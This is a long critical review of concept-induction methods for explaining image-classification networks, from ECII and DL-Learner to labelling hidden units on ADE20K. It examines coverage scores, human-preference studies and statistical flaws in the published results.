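They calculated these coverage figures with a full reasoner, except for ECII on the largest knowledge base, where this was not feasible. On the smallest, they stopped DL-Learner after ten minutes, but it had already reached 0.926 after five, so the ratio of nearly 300 to 1 exaggerates the difference. On the two largest, DL-Learner's best answer after 75 minutes was still "contains something", which covers every photograph, so the 0.375 is just the share of positive photographs.

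ECII was much faster in all four cases, but its answers were much worse on the two smaller knowledge bases. Its own lists also overestimated the answers' coverage there, giving 0.744 and 0.846 where the full reasoner gave 0.416 and 0.673. Sarker and Hitzler attribute a similar discrepancy on one of the small benchmarks to statements with "or" in the ontology, which the lists handle badly. Exceptions probably contribute too, because the full reasoner accepts "not a truck" only if it can prove it.

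DL-Learner is slow partly because it uses a standard reasoner, so its approximate mode is a fairer comparison. Sarker and Hitzler gave that mode the same time as ECII and scored both without a full reasoner. ECII scored higher on all four ADE20K knowledge bases, with 0.744 against 0.263 on the smallest and 0.660 against 0.608 on the largest. When ECII kept shared classes instead of deleting them, its score on the smallest rose to 1.000 and its running time increased from 2 to 24 seconds.

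ECII is slow on some kinds of data. In *Neural Class Expression Synthesis*, Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues (2023) ran ECII and DL-Learner's CELOE algorithm on four other knowledge bases, two about chemical compounds, one about the New Testament and one about European history. ECII took between 635 and 3,736 seconds per problem on average, and CELOE took between 46 and 281. They limited CELOE to 300 seconds and set no limit for ECII, which widens the gap, but CELOE also found better descriptions on three of the four. The atoms and bonds in a chemical compound connect to one another, while a tagged photograph is only a list of objects, which is the kind of data Sarker and Hitzler designed ECII for.

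### When negative examples dominate

Both programs rank expressions by coverage, which works well when P and N are of similar size, as with the warehouses. Suppose instead that a hidden unit responds strongly to 10 photographs and weakly to 990. All 10 positives show a car, and so do 20 of the negatives. One of the positives also shows a fire hydrant, which appears in no other photograph. "Contains some fire hydrant" sorts that photograph and all 990 negatives correctly, so its coverage is 991/1,000. "Contains some car" sorts all 10 positives and 970 negatives correctly, so its coverage is 980/1,000. Coverage therefore ranks the fire hydrant above the car, and even an expression that covers no photographs would rank above the car, at 990/1,000.

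The F1 score avoids this by ignoring the negatives that an expression correctly leaves out. It combines precision, the share of covered examples that are positive, with recall, the share of positives that the expression covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Expression | Coverage | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covers nothing | 0.990 | undefined | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
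| contains some fire hydrant | 0.991 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| contains some car | 0.980 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

Coverage and F1 also diverge in practice. Kouagou and colleagues take all individuals that fit a hidden target expression as positives and draw the negatives from the rest of the knowledge base. On one of the chemical knowledge bases, one of their own neural methods averaged 99.3% on coverage but only 67.1% on F1. In a problem from the other chemical knowledge base, a program fell back on ⊤, which had an F1 of 3.15%. Since ⊤ has a recall of 1, its precision must have been about 1.6%, so about 1.6% of the examples were positive. An expression that fit no individuals would have scored about 98.4% on coverage.

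F1 has the opposite bias when positives dominate. With 990 positives and 10 negatives, the explanation "contains something" scores 0.995. DL-Learner offers F1 as an option but uses coverage by default. ECII, as Sarker and Hitzler describe it, uses only coverage.

A researcher who has to use coverage can instead draw a smaller set of negatives. With 10 of the 990 chosen at random, the fire hydrant's coverage falls to 11/20, or 0.55. The car appears in about one in fifty of the negatives, so its coverage would average 0.99.

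## Explaining which class the network chose

After the warehouse experiment, Sarker and colleagues ran four more with ADE20K photographs, SUMO and DL-Learner. They give one example description from each.

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Description | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 workrooms | 8 warehouses | ∃contains.(DurableGood ⊓ ¬ForestProduct) | contains some durable good that is not a forest product |
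| 8 warehouses | 4 workrooms | ∀contains.(¬Furniture ⊓ ¬IndustrialSupply) | contains neither furniture nor industrial supplies |
| 8 markets | 8 warehouses, 4 workrooms | ∃contains.SentientAgent | contains some sentient agent |
| 4 mountains | 8 warehouses, 4 workrooms | ∃contains.BodyOfWater | contains some body of water |

SUMO's durable goods include furniture, machinery and appliances. The exception for forest products probably comes from an image of an outdoor warehouse with timber, which SUMO presumably counts as a durable good too.

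The first two rows use the same twelve photographs with the groups swapped. Under the closed-world reading, if a description fits one group perfectly, its negation fits the other group perfectly. DL-Learner could therefore have described the workrooms as containing some furniture or industrial supplies, or the warehouses as containing no durable goods except forest products. Instead, it found two descriptions that are not negations of each other.

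The mountain description depends heavily on the choice of negative examples. All four mountain photographs show a river or a lake, so water separates them from warehouses and workrooms, though it would not separate them from a beach. Sarker and colleagues note that water does not always indicate a mountain, and suggest that a reader of the description could anticipate some misclassifications. But the description would help with this only if the network relied on water, and the experiment gives no reason to think that any network does.

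### A shelf that is not furniture and a man without a tag

Sarker and colleagues explain that the simpler description "contains no furniture" is not enough to identify the warehouses, because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. At least one workroom must therefore have a shelf but nothing classed as furniture in SUMO. DL-Learner needed the extra condition about industrial supplies, which include machinery, to exclude that workroom.

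Moving Shelf under Furniture would fix this by excluding the workroom, but two of the indoor warehouses in the first experiment, n1 and n3, also have shelves. If they are among the eight warehouses here, "contains no furniture" would exclude them too. A single statement in the ontology can therefore determine whether furniture distinguishes these rooms, even though the photographs and any network's response to them would stay the same.

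The market description, "contains some sentient agent", has a different fault: it is counted as sorting all 20 photographs correctly only because a tag is missing. Every market photograph shows people. None of the warehouse or workroom photographs is tagged as showing any, but one warehouse photograph shows a man driving a forklift. The tags used for it include neither "man" nor "person", so the knowledge base does not entail that it contains a sentient agent, and the search counts it as correctly excluded. With the man tagged, coverage would fall to 19/20, or 0.95.

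Sarker and colleagues suggest that such cases could be useful, because someone who asks the system for an explanation might notice that the software had missed the man and correct the decision. But here the man is missing only from the tags, and a network would still receive the pixels that show him. If the network correctly classified the photograph as "warehouse", that would be evidence that a person in the picture is not enough to make it choose "market", which would count against the description. Because the tag is missing, however, the search treats the photograph as support for the description.

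### No network took part

The larger objection is that all five experiments used ADE20K's scene labels in place of a network's output. In a footnote, Sarker and colleagues concede that treating the labels as output is not strictly accurate for the dataset's training images, but say this does not matter for a demonstration.

The paper describes its results as very preliminary, but the experiments show that it is feasible to use DL-Learner to turn tags and a general-purpose ontology into readable descriptions. However, these descriptions are of the difference between two sets of photographs. The search would return "contains some body of water" whether the network relies on rivers, relies on peaks, or has not been trained.

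When researchers sort photographs by predicted class, their groups differ from the dataset's own groups only where the network makes a mistake. Running a network that classified every photograph correctly would therefore have changed nothing. This makes the difficulty worse, because it means the mistakes are the only part of the search's input that is specific to the network.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, trained six networks on ten ADE20K scenes. The best one classified 86.46% of the validation photographs correctly and got about one in seven wrong.

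The six photographs from the first experiment can illustrate the effect of one misclassification. Suppose a network classifies n2, an indoor warehouse with a box, a floor, a wall, a ceiling and a product, as an outdoor warehouse. The positive examples are now p1, p2, p3 and n2, and the negative examples are n1 and n3.

| Description | Coverage with the dataset's labels | Coverage with n2 misclassified |
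|---|---|---|
| contains some building | 6/6 | 5/6 |
| contains nothing that is a floor | 6/6 | 5/6 |
| contains nothing that is a shelf | 5/6 | 6/6 |

Under the closed-world reading, "contains nothing that is a shelf" now fits perfectly, and the descriptions based on the building and the floor no longer do. The absence of a shelf from n2 may be a coincidence, but the description is now a guess about this particular network, which a researcher could test on other indoor warehouses without shelves.

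In a larger collection, the mistakes may have no such effect. If the network misclassifies one photograph in seven, a description that fits the true scene perfectly will still match the network's choice for at least six in seven, and the search may find nothing better. It would then return a description of the true scene and treat the mistakes as noise. To prevent this, a researcher could compare photographs of a single scene, for instance using kitchens that the network classifies as "dining room" as the positive examples and kitchens that it classifies correctly as the negative ones. The true scene cannot account for the difference because it is the same in both groups.

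### Recognising objects and choosing the right scene

In the same year, members of the same group did study a real network, though without an ontology. In *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017) asked whether a network that recognises the objects in a scene also tends to name the scene correctly.

They took AlexNet, an early convolutional network already trained on another collection of scene photographs, and trained it further on 16 ADE20K scenes. The network classified 74.9% of the test photographs correctly. They then selected 50 photographs of each scene, 800 in all, containing 370 kinds of object, and measured how well the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer picked out each kind of object.

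The measurement uses deconvolution, a technique that traces a channel's activations back to the pixels that caused them. For each object in a photograph, a program selects the channel whose pixels best match the object's segmentation mask. It then keeps adding the channel that improves the match most, until the gain is 0.01 or less. The recognition score is the intersection over union of the mask and the pixels from all the selected channels, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. In one bedroom, the bed scored 0.802, a chair 0.287 and some stairs 0.225. The median over all objects was 0.284.

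These scores are probably inflated. The program selects channels separately for each photograph, with access to the mask, so a high score means only that some combination of channels fits the object in that photograph, not that the network has a fixed set of channels for beds. Large objects also have an advantage, since channels that responded to the entire photograph would score 0.6 on a bed that filled 60% of it.

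Xie and colleagues compared the average recognition score for each scene with the network's accuracy on that scene. The correlation was only 0.187, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Airport terminals may show why. The network performed poorly on this scene, although its average scores for floors (0.585) and ceilings (0.559) there were high. Floors and ceilings appeared in at least 45 of the 50 airport photographs, but they also appear in most other indoor scenes. An object can therefore appear in nearly every photograph of a class, and have a high recognition score, without helping the network choose that class. A search over tags would still return "contains some floor" as an explanation if all the negative examples were outdoor scenes.

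To separate generic objects from distinctive ones, Xie and colleagues gave each object a uniqueness score:

uniqueness = 1 − (number of scene classes with the object) / 16

Walls occur in 15 of the 16 classes, so they score 0.063. Xie and colleagues then kept only the objects that appear in more than 40% of a scene's sampled photographs. They called an object "unique" if it scored above 0.55 and "misleading" otherwise. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.454 with recognition of unique objects (p = 0.078) and −0.528 with recognition of misleading objects (p = 0.036). The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

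The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. Each correlation rests on 16 points, one per scene. Xie and colleagues also chose the two cut-offs by trying values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05, up to 441 combinations, and picking the pair that gave the highest correlation for a score combining both kinds of object. The p-values do not account for this search. Even a reliable correlation would not show that recognising a floor causes mistakes, since scenes full of generic objects may be harder to tell apart. Xie and colleagues plan to hide rare objects in the photographs and observe the effect on classification, which would test more directly what the network uses.

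### Asking people to choose between explanations

The group's later work on explaining differences between scenes tested instead whether the explanations make sense to people. In *Towards human-compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2023) used ECII with the Wikipedia hierarchy. They showed participants a plain list of the class names in ECII's highest-rated results, because most people cannot read description logic. The list is easy to read but does not show whether the original expression joined the names with "and" or "or".

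Widmer and colleagues had participants compare lists from people, ECII and a semi-random process for 45 pairs of image sets. The two sets in each pair came from different scene categories, such as bakery and apartment building. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) reports that participants chose people's lists over ECII's 87% of the time and found ECII's lists more meaningful than the semi-random ones.

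Barua and colleagues kept the 45 pairs and the existing lists from people and ECII, but replaced the semi-random lists with lists from GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. Each image set had eight photographs and each list had seven entries. GPT-4 and ECII received only the object tags, while the three people who contributed to the human lists saw the photographs without tags or scene names. Widmer and colleagues had compiled the human lists for the earlier study by taking the concepts that all three people mentioned, then those that two mentioned, and filling any remaining places at random.

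Barua and colleagues recruited 300 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 35 who failed more than one of five attention checks. The other 265 each made all three comparisons for 15 pairs of image sets, which gives 3,975 choices per comparison.

| Comparison | Choices for the first | Choices for the second | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
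| People and ECII | 3,282 | 693 | 83% |
| People and GPT-4 | 2,762 | 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 and ECII | 2,514 | 1,461 | 63% |

The results varied widely between pairs. GPT-4's list beat the human one for eight of the 45 pairs and lost to ECII's for twelve. For bakeries against apartment buildings, ECII's list was "basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall", while GPT-4's included entries such as "bakery shop" and "pastry display". Participants preferred GPT-4's list to ECII's by 72 to 12, and to the human list by 63 to 21. For beauty salons against forest paths, GPT-4's list included "public transport" and lost to ECII's by 66 to 22. Barua and colleagues suspect that the error came from object tags such as "streetcar".

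### Why preference does not measure faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to a network if it names what the network's output depends on. The participants had no way to judge this, because Barua and colleagues asked them about the photographs, specifically which list better represented what the images in group A had and those in group B lacked. The researchers had also chosen the photographs without using a network, by drawing each set at random from a scene category.

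In the example of bakeries and apartment buildings, one network might identify a bakery by its bread, and another by its floor and ceiling, because photographs of apartment buildings mostly show the outside. If both networks sort all 16 photographs correctly, participants would see the same groups and the same lists for both, and would have no reason to vote differently. Yet ECII's unpopular list would describe the second network more accurately than "bakery shop" does. People are likely to prefer a list that matches what they know about bakeries, so an explanation that reveals a network's reliance on the background may get especially few votes.

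The same problem affects the human lists, which Barua and colleagues call the "gold standard". These lists may well be the best available descriptions of the photographs, but the people who wrote them had never seen a network's output, so the lists cannot be a gold standard for explaining it. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that further work must establish how GPT-4's concepts relate to network activations. Dalal and colleagues mention the preference result in their 2026 paper on labelling hidden units, but the lists that participants judged described scene categories rather than hidden units.

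Human preference is a useful measure because a faithful explanation is of little help if nobody can understand it. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) makes this point and proposes a score that combines faithfulness with preference.

Barua and colleagues describe using logistic regression for their scene classification task, rather than a convolutional network. Logistic regression is a simple model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each scene. Its inputs were the object tags, so it has a weight for "bread" and a weight for "ceiling", and a researcher can check directly whether an explanation includes the tags with large weights. A convolutional network takes pixels as input, so it has no such weights to check.

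It is better to ask participants what the model will predict. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), participants recognised concepts in an image and used an explanation to guess the model's prediction. An explanation that sounds sensible but does not match the model should lead to wrong guesses. However, people can also guess correctly from a wrong explanation. If every bakery photograph has both bread and a tiled floor, an explanation based on bread will lead to correct guesses even if the network uses only the tiles.

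To separate the two, a researcher has to intervene. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, learn logical rules from a convolutional network's decisions, for example that a teapot, unlike a vase, has a spout to the right of its handle. They then mask individual concepts in the network's decision process to find which ones its predictions depend on. In the bakery example, the network that uses the tiles should still predict "bakery" when the researcher masks the bread.

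## Naming what hidden units respond to

Researchers can sort photographs into groups by how strongly each one activates a hidden unit. These groups depend on the network's internals, even if the network classifies every photograph correctly. Since 2023, Dalal, Hitzler and their collaborators have used such groups to give hidden units names such as "skyscraper", and they test each name on images they did not use to find it.

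Dalal and colleagues trained a ResNet50V2 network, the most accurate of the six they tried, to recognise ten ADE20K scenes: bathroom, bedroom, building facade, conference room, dining room, highway, kitchen, living room, skyscraper and street. They picked the scenes with the most photographs, 6,187 in all, and deliberately included some that should share objects. They trained the network on the photographs and scene labels, but not the object tags.

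The analysis covered the last hidden layer, a dense layer of 64 units, because units this close to the output are the most likely to respond to the kinds of object named in the tags.

### How a unit gets its label

Dalal and colleagues ran the trained network on 1,370 probe images and recorded each unit's highest activation. Fourteen units stayed at zero on every image, which left 50 to explain. As in the group's tutorial, each unit's positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and its negative examples were images that activated it to at most 20%. They used the ECII description with the highest coverage as the unit's target label.

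They call the two cut-offs "ad-hoc". In an earlier version of the work, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) used different cut-offs, counting an image as positive if it reached half of the unit's maximum activation, or in one variant if it activated the unit at all. They analysed only the 29 units that responded to more than half of the probe images, and merged ECII's first 50 descriptions of each unit into a list of keywords. The list for unit 5 had 15 words, including "chair", "lamp", "table" and "window", and would fit almost any furnished room.

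The later labels are much more specific, and some are odd, such as "tanklid, slipper" and "spatula, nuts". The stricter cut-off may be part of the reason, because fewer images reach 80% of a unit's maximum than reach 50%. When positives are scarce, coverage favours objects that appear in almost no other photograph.

Dalal and colleagues read a two-word label as a conjunction, so "footboard, chain" means that the photograph shows both a footboard and a chain. But the expressions in the earlier version have the form ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed), which in ALC describes a photograph with a single object that is both a table and a bed. The reading they intend would be written (∃imageContains.Table) ⊓ (∃imageContains.Bed).

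### Unit 1 and the crosswalks

Unit 1's highest activation on any probe image was 10.90, so its positive examples have activations of at least 8.72 and its negative examples have activations of at most 2.18. ECII's best description was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994, although Dalal and colleagues note that some of the positive examples may not show a crosswalk.

The researchers tested unit 1's label on 233 new images, which they collected by searching Google Images for the label. They used 186 of these to decide whether to accept the label and kept the other 47 for a statistical test. Of the 186, 165 activated unit 1, a target activation rate of 88.7%. The non-target activation rate, the share of images retrieved for other units' labels that also activated unit 1, was 28.9%.

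Dalal and colleagues call a label confirmed if its target rate is at least 80%, regardless of its non-target rate. "Cross_walk" meets this condition, and it did about as well on the 47 held-out images, 43 of which (91.5%) activated the unit.

Most of the crosswalk images that did not activate the unit are computer graphics rather than photographs, and one shows mainly sky, with only a sign to indicate a crosswalk. Some of the non-target images that did activate it came from searches for "central_reservation" (the strip that divides a highway), "road and car" and "fire_hydrant". Dalal and colleagues suspect that other things found on roads triggered the unit. An image counts as a target only if the search term was "cross_walk", so some of these non-target images may also contain a crosswalk. The non-target rate can therefore include correct responses.

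Search terms can also return images that don't match the intended concept. In the earlier version of the study, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch model of that name, and "base" returned images ranging from bed frames to military bases. Dalal and colleagues removed duplicates but did not otherwise filter the results.

### Twenty of fifty labels

Of the 50 labels, 20 met the 80% condition. The following selection from Dalal and colleagues' 2026 tables shows how much the rates vary.

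| Unit | Label | Coverage | Target rate | Non-target rate | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% | yes |
| 16 | mountain, bushes | 0.995 | 87.0% | 25.0% | yes |
| 1 | cross_walk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | yes |
| 0 | building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% | yes |
| 43 | central_reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | yes |
| 28 | flooring, fluorescent_tube | 1.000 | 38.3% | 33.2% | no |
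| 20 | fire_hydrant | 0.990 | 5.7% | 13.2% | no |
| 60 | paper_towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% | no |

Coverage does not predict which labels will fail. It exceeded 0.96 for every active unit, and the only label with perfect coverage failed. Average coverage was 0.993 for the 20 confirmed labels and 0.992 for the other 30.

The likely explanation is a shortage of positive examples, which lets a description score well just by excluding the negatives. Unit 20 resembles the invented fire hydrant example in the discussion of coverage. Its label has a coverage of 0.990, yet fire hydrants activate the unit less often than other images do. The test on new images is therefore necessary, because the search score does not distinguish a good label from a useless one.

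Dalal and colleagues then tested the 20 confirmed labels on the images they had kept back, using the Mann-Whitney U test. This test ranks all the images by activation and checks whether the target images rank higher than chance would explain, without assuming any particular distribution of activations. For unit 1, the z-score was −8.92, nearly nine standard deviations from what chance would give. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at p < 0.05. The exception was "building" (p = 0.0995), the label for unit 0, which activated for 81% of target images and 73% of the others.

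Twenty tests at this level would produce one false success on average if none of the labels meant anything. A common correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. "Slope" (p = 0.0209) and "footboard, chain" (p = 0.0049) would then also fail, leaving 17 results that are too strong to attribute to chance.

But a label can pass this test and still be uninformative, because the test establishes only that a unit tends to respond more strongly to target images, and the unit may also respond to nearly everything else. "Central_reservation" passed easily, although 85% of non-target images activated unit 43. ECII's third suggestion for the same unit, "mountain", also met the 80% condition and passed the statistical test, though the unit was activated by 88.5% of non-target images as well as 99.4% of target images. Perhaps the unit responds to open outdoor views, which would account for both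 labels.

Unit 3 poses a similar problem. Its first two labels, "night_table" and "pillow", both succeeded, but web images of either will often show a bedroom, which is one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. The results therefore don't establish whether the unit responds to these objects or to bedrooms in general. GPT-4, which received tags from the same kind of sorted images, proposed "Bedroom", and 97.6% of bedroom images activated the unit. A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities with photographs of night tables in a shop and of bedrooms without night tables.

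### Second and third suggestions

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Dalal and colleagues repeated the procedure with ECII's second- and third-ranked descriptions. They confirmed 14 of the second-ranked labels and 13 of the third-ranked ones, and all 27 passed the statistical test. Most of these belong to units that already had a confirmed label, so including them raises the number of units with a confirmed label only from 20 to 23.

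For unit 62, one of the three additional units, the first and second labels were both "sideboard", but only 21% to 22% of sideboard images activated it. The third label, "buffet", had the same coverage (0.991) but a target rate of 83.6%. "Buffet" can mean a sideboard, which would explain why both words fitted the same probe images. It can also mean a meal where guests serve themselves, and a web search probably returns many pictures of food on tables. If so, the confirmed label means something different from the ADE20K tag, and "buffet" succeeded where "sideboard" failed because of the images the search engine returned for each word.

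### What counts as an activation

Dalal and colleagues state in the 2023 paper that an image activates a unit if it produces at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation. By that definition, 43 of the 47 crosswalk images would have activations of 8.72 or more for unit 1. But they report a mean activation of 4.17 and a median of 4.13 for the same images.

These figures cannot all be correct. Activations here are never negative, so if 43 images had at least 8.72 each, the mean would be at least

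43 × 8.72 / 47 ≈ 7.98

even if the other four images were at zero. The median would also have to be at least 8.72. The non-target images show the same conflict: 28.9% of them supposedly reach 8.72, which would require a mean of at least 2.52, but the reported mean is 0.67.

The 2026 tables suggest that some non-target rates reported for the 80% cut-off were actually measured for any activation above zero. One table, with a caption that still gives the 80% cut-off, lists rates of 48.761% for "edifice, skyscraper" and 24.969% for "mountain, bushes". Dalal and colleagues list exactly the same figures under "above 0" in a later table with several cut-offs. In that table, the rate for "cross_walk" is 28.2% above zero, 6.8% above a fifth of the maximum and 0.5% above three fifths. The rate above four fifths can be no higher than 0.5%, so it cannot be 29%.

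The medians provide an independent check. If a unit "activates" whenever its output is above zero, its non-target median should be zero when fewer than half of the non-target images activate it, and positive when more than half do. This holds for all 20 confirmed units. For example, unit 30 has a non-target rate of 49.93% and a median of 0.00, while unit 8 has a rate of 54.40% and a median of 0.32.

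The published rates therefore almost certainly count any activation above zero, which is a much weaker condition for confirming a label than the one stated in the 2023 paper. Under the stated condition, "cross_walk" would have failed on the 47 images, because a median of 4.13 means that fewer than half of them reached 8.72. In their 2026 account of unit 1, Dalal and colleagues no longer mention 8.72 when they count activations, but they do not point out the correction.

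The weaker condition is reasonable to study, but it changes what the experiment tests. ECII derives the label "cross_walk" from the few photographs that activate unit 1 most strongly. The web images then test whether crosswalks activate the unit at all. On average, they produce 38% of its maximum activation. This falls between the ranges for positive and negative examples, so the original search would have excluded a typical crosswalk image.

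### Error margins and buffets

Anyone using a label needs to know how often it is wrong when the unit activates. Dalal and colleagues try to estimate this with what they call "error margins". They take ECII's top three labels for each unit, keep those with a target rate above 80%, and measure the non-target rate for activation above zero and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the unit's maximum.

For "buffet" and unit 62, the non-target rates are 32.7%, 12.4%, 3.7% and 0.8%. Dalal and colleagues take the second figure to mean that if a new image activates unit 62 above 20% of its maximum, the network has detected a buffet, and that this detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

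This does not follow. The 12.4% is the share of images without a buffet that activate the unit. The share of activations that come from images without a buffet is a different quantity, and it depends on how common buffets are. Suppose that 2% of photographs show a buffet and that 80% of those activate the unit above the cut-off. Among 1,000 photographs:

| | Photographs | Activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
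| With a buffet | 20 | 16 |
| Without a buffet | 980 | about 121 |

The unit activates for about 137 photographs, and 121 of these have no buffet, so about 88% of the detections are wrong. In general, if b is the share of images that show the object, t the target rate and n the non-target rate, then

share of wrong detections = n(1 − b) / (n(1 − b) + tb)

With t at 80%, buffets would have to appear in about 52% of all photographs before the share of wrong detections fell to 12.4%.

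The assumed 80% is also close to the best case, because only 83.6% of buffet images activate the unit at all, so no more than that can exceed a fifth of its maximum. The 2026 table of error margins gives target rates only for activations above zero. This makes the low non-target rates at stricter cut-offs hard to interpret, because raising the cut-off removes correct detections as well as false ones. For unit 1, a cut-off at 40% of the maximum is 4.36. The non-target rate there is only 1.5%, but the median activation for the 47 crosswalk images is 4.13, so the unit would miss more than half of them.

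The confusion matters in practice because ConceptLens, an online demonstration tool, also displays the error margin for each concept it detects in a user's uploaded image. Dalal and colleagues say that a lower percentage means higher confidence in the detection. Someone who uploads a photograph of an office and sees "buffet" with a margin of 12.4% would naturally conclude that the photograph probably shows a buffet.

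### Four units for skyscrapers

A network can spread information over several units, so a combination of units may detect a concept more reliably than any single unit. Even 64 units have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, far too many to test. Dalal and colleagues therefore test only combinations of units with related labels. For "skyscraper", the candidate units are 22, 26, 54 and 63. An image counts as a detection only if it activates every unit in the chosen combination.

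| Units | Target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 0 | Non-target rate, above 20% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| all four | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

Each added unit adds a condition, so it can only lower both rates, but the non-target rate falls much faster. Going from unit 22 alone to all four units lowers the target rate by about 19 percentage points and removes three quarters of the false detections above zero.

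The units' errors are not independent. If they were, units 22, 54 and 63 would all activate above zero on about 20% of non-target images (0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516), but they do so on 29%, perhaps because some images without skyscrapers show other tall buildings or a city skyline. "Skyscraper" is also one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise, so it is unsurprising that several units in the last hidden layer respond to it. Objects that do not correspond to a scene may have fewer related units to combine.

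Suppose again that 2% of photographs show the object. With a cut-off at 20% of the maximum, unit 22 alone would produce about 215 false detections per 1,000 photographs and at most 20 correct ones. All four units together would produce about nine false detections and at most 16 correct ones. At least a third of these detections would still be wrong, but the large improvement over a single unit is the strongest argument in these experiments for analysing units in groups.

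### Do the margins hold on other images?

Dalal and colleagues measured the error margins on web images, then checked them on a different set of 1,050 random ADE20K images. They had crowd workers add missing tags and recalculated the non-target rates for 33 labels at all four cut-offs. If the margins are reliable, the new rates should be no higher than the old ones.

Dalal and colleagues tested this in two steps. They first ran a Mann-Whitney test for each label and cut-off and kept the cases with p < 0.05. For those cases, they then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the paired rates from the two sets of images. They conclude that the rates are significantly lower on ADE20K at every cut-off. The last two columns below are counts from their tables.

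| Cut-off | Labels passing step one | p-value in step two | Passing labels with a higher rate on ADE20K | All 33 labels: higher rate on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 13 | 0.0001 | 0 | 5 |
| above 20% | 15 | 0.0004 | 2 | 5 |
| above 40% | 21 | 0.048 | 8 | 15 |
| above 60% | 23 | 0.058 | 11 | 18 |

At the strictest cut-off, the p-value is 0.058, above the paper's own limit of 0.05, and more than half of the labels have a higher rate on ADE20K than on web images. For example, the rate for "cross_walk" above 40% of the maximum rises from 1.5% to 9.8%. The rate for "buffet" rises to 25.8%, although 12.4% was meant to be an upper limit. Under the same assumptions as before, about 94% of buffet detections would then be wrong.

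The first step is also hard to make sense of. Its stated purpose was to find labels with a higher rate on web images, but "cross_walk" passes at 40% (p = 0.0006) even though its rate is six times as high on ADE20K. Perhaps the test compared activation strengths instead of the share above the cut-off. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, a 2024 summary of her doctoral project, Dalal had planned to compare activation strengths and to require p < 0.005 in the first step. That threshold would have excluded 11 of the 72 cases that passed.

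Even if the first step worked as intended, it would undermine the second, because if it selects labels whose rates fell, a second test on the same labels will show that rates fell. Dalal and colleagues also pool all four cut-offs into one test and obtain a p-value of about 0.0000006. But pooling counts the same label up to four times, and the largest differences come from the cut-off at zero.

Above zero, 28 of the 33 non-target rates are lower on ADE20K than on the web images, often by a wide margin. The rate for "pillow", for example, falls from 46.5% to 12.5%. However, a non-target rate depends on which other images a researcher includes. The web images came from searches for other units' labels, so they contain many roads, bathroom fittings and kitchen utensils, while the ADE20K images are a random sample of scenes. A rate measured on one mixture of images may not hold on another, such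 as a user's own photographs.

### Training the network again

The results so far all come from one trained network. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler automated the procedure and applied it to five newly trained ResNet50V2 networks, each with 64 units in its last hidden layer. One learned the original ten scenes, and the others learned different or larger selections from ADE20K. The tests on web images were smaller, using 80 images per label to confirm the label and 20 for the statistical test.

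| Scenes | Images | Validation accuracy | Labels confirmed | Also passed the statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original ten (2023 network) | 6,187 | 86.5% | 20 | 19 |
| original ten, trained again | 6,187 | 87.5% | 19 | 15 |
| second ten | 983 | 75.0% | 23 | 17 |
| third ten | 676 | 89.1% | in an online appendix | 15 |
| all 30 | 7,846 | 79.1% | 19 | 19 |
| the 30 and 20 more | 8,741 | 76.9% | 8 | 7 |

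Akkamahadevi and colleagues consider these results comparable to the original ones, and the totals for the first four new networks are similar. They note with some concern that unit 22, formerly "skyscraper", became "bus and autobus" when they trained a network on the original scenes again. This comparison means little, because the order of units in a dense layer is arbitrary. Training starts from partly random weights, so unit 9 in the second network may respond to what unit 22 responded to in the first. A more useful test is whether the same labels return anywhere in the layer. Several do, including "skyscraper" (for units 9 and 13), "night table" and "mountain and bushes".

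The totals also include many repeated labels. Of the 17 successful labels for the second set of scenes, ten are "mountain", so there are only eight different labels. Nine of the ten scenes in this set are indoors, such as attics, corridors and offices, and the tenth is "snowy mountain". A unit that responded to snow, sky or daylight could help the network pick out that scene, and "mountain" would fit its positive examples whichever of these it responded to. The units labelled "mountain" vary greatly in selectivity. In the statistical test, 22% of non-target images activated unit 8, while 91% activated unit 54.

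Unit 13 in the same set shows why the second test is necessary. It received the label "counter and bulletin board", and 97.5% of the images for that label activated it, but so did 96.9% of all the other images. The label therefore met the 80% condition but failed the Mann-Whitney test.

With 50 scenes, the number of successful labels drops to seven. Akkamahadevi and colleagues suggest that the new scenes had too few images and that units probably had to respond to several categories at once. The second explanation seems plausible, since the layer still had only 64 units for five times as many scenes. If so, single-unit labels will become less useful as networks learn more classes (often a thousand in common image recognition networks), unless the layer grows too.

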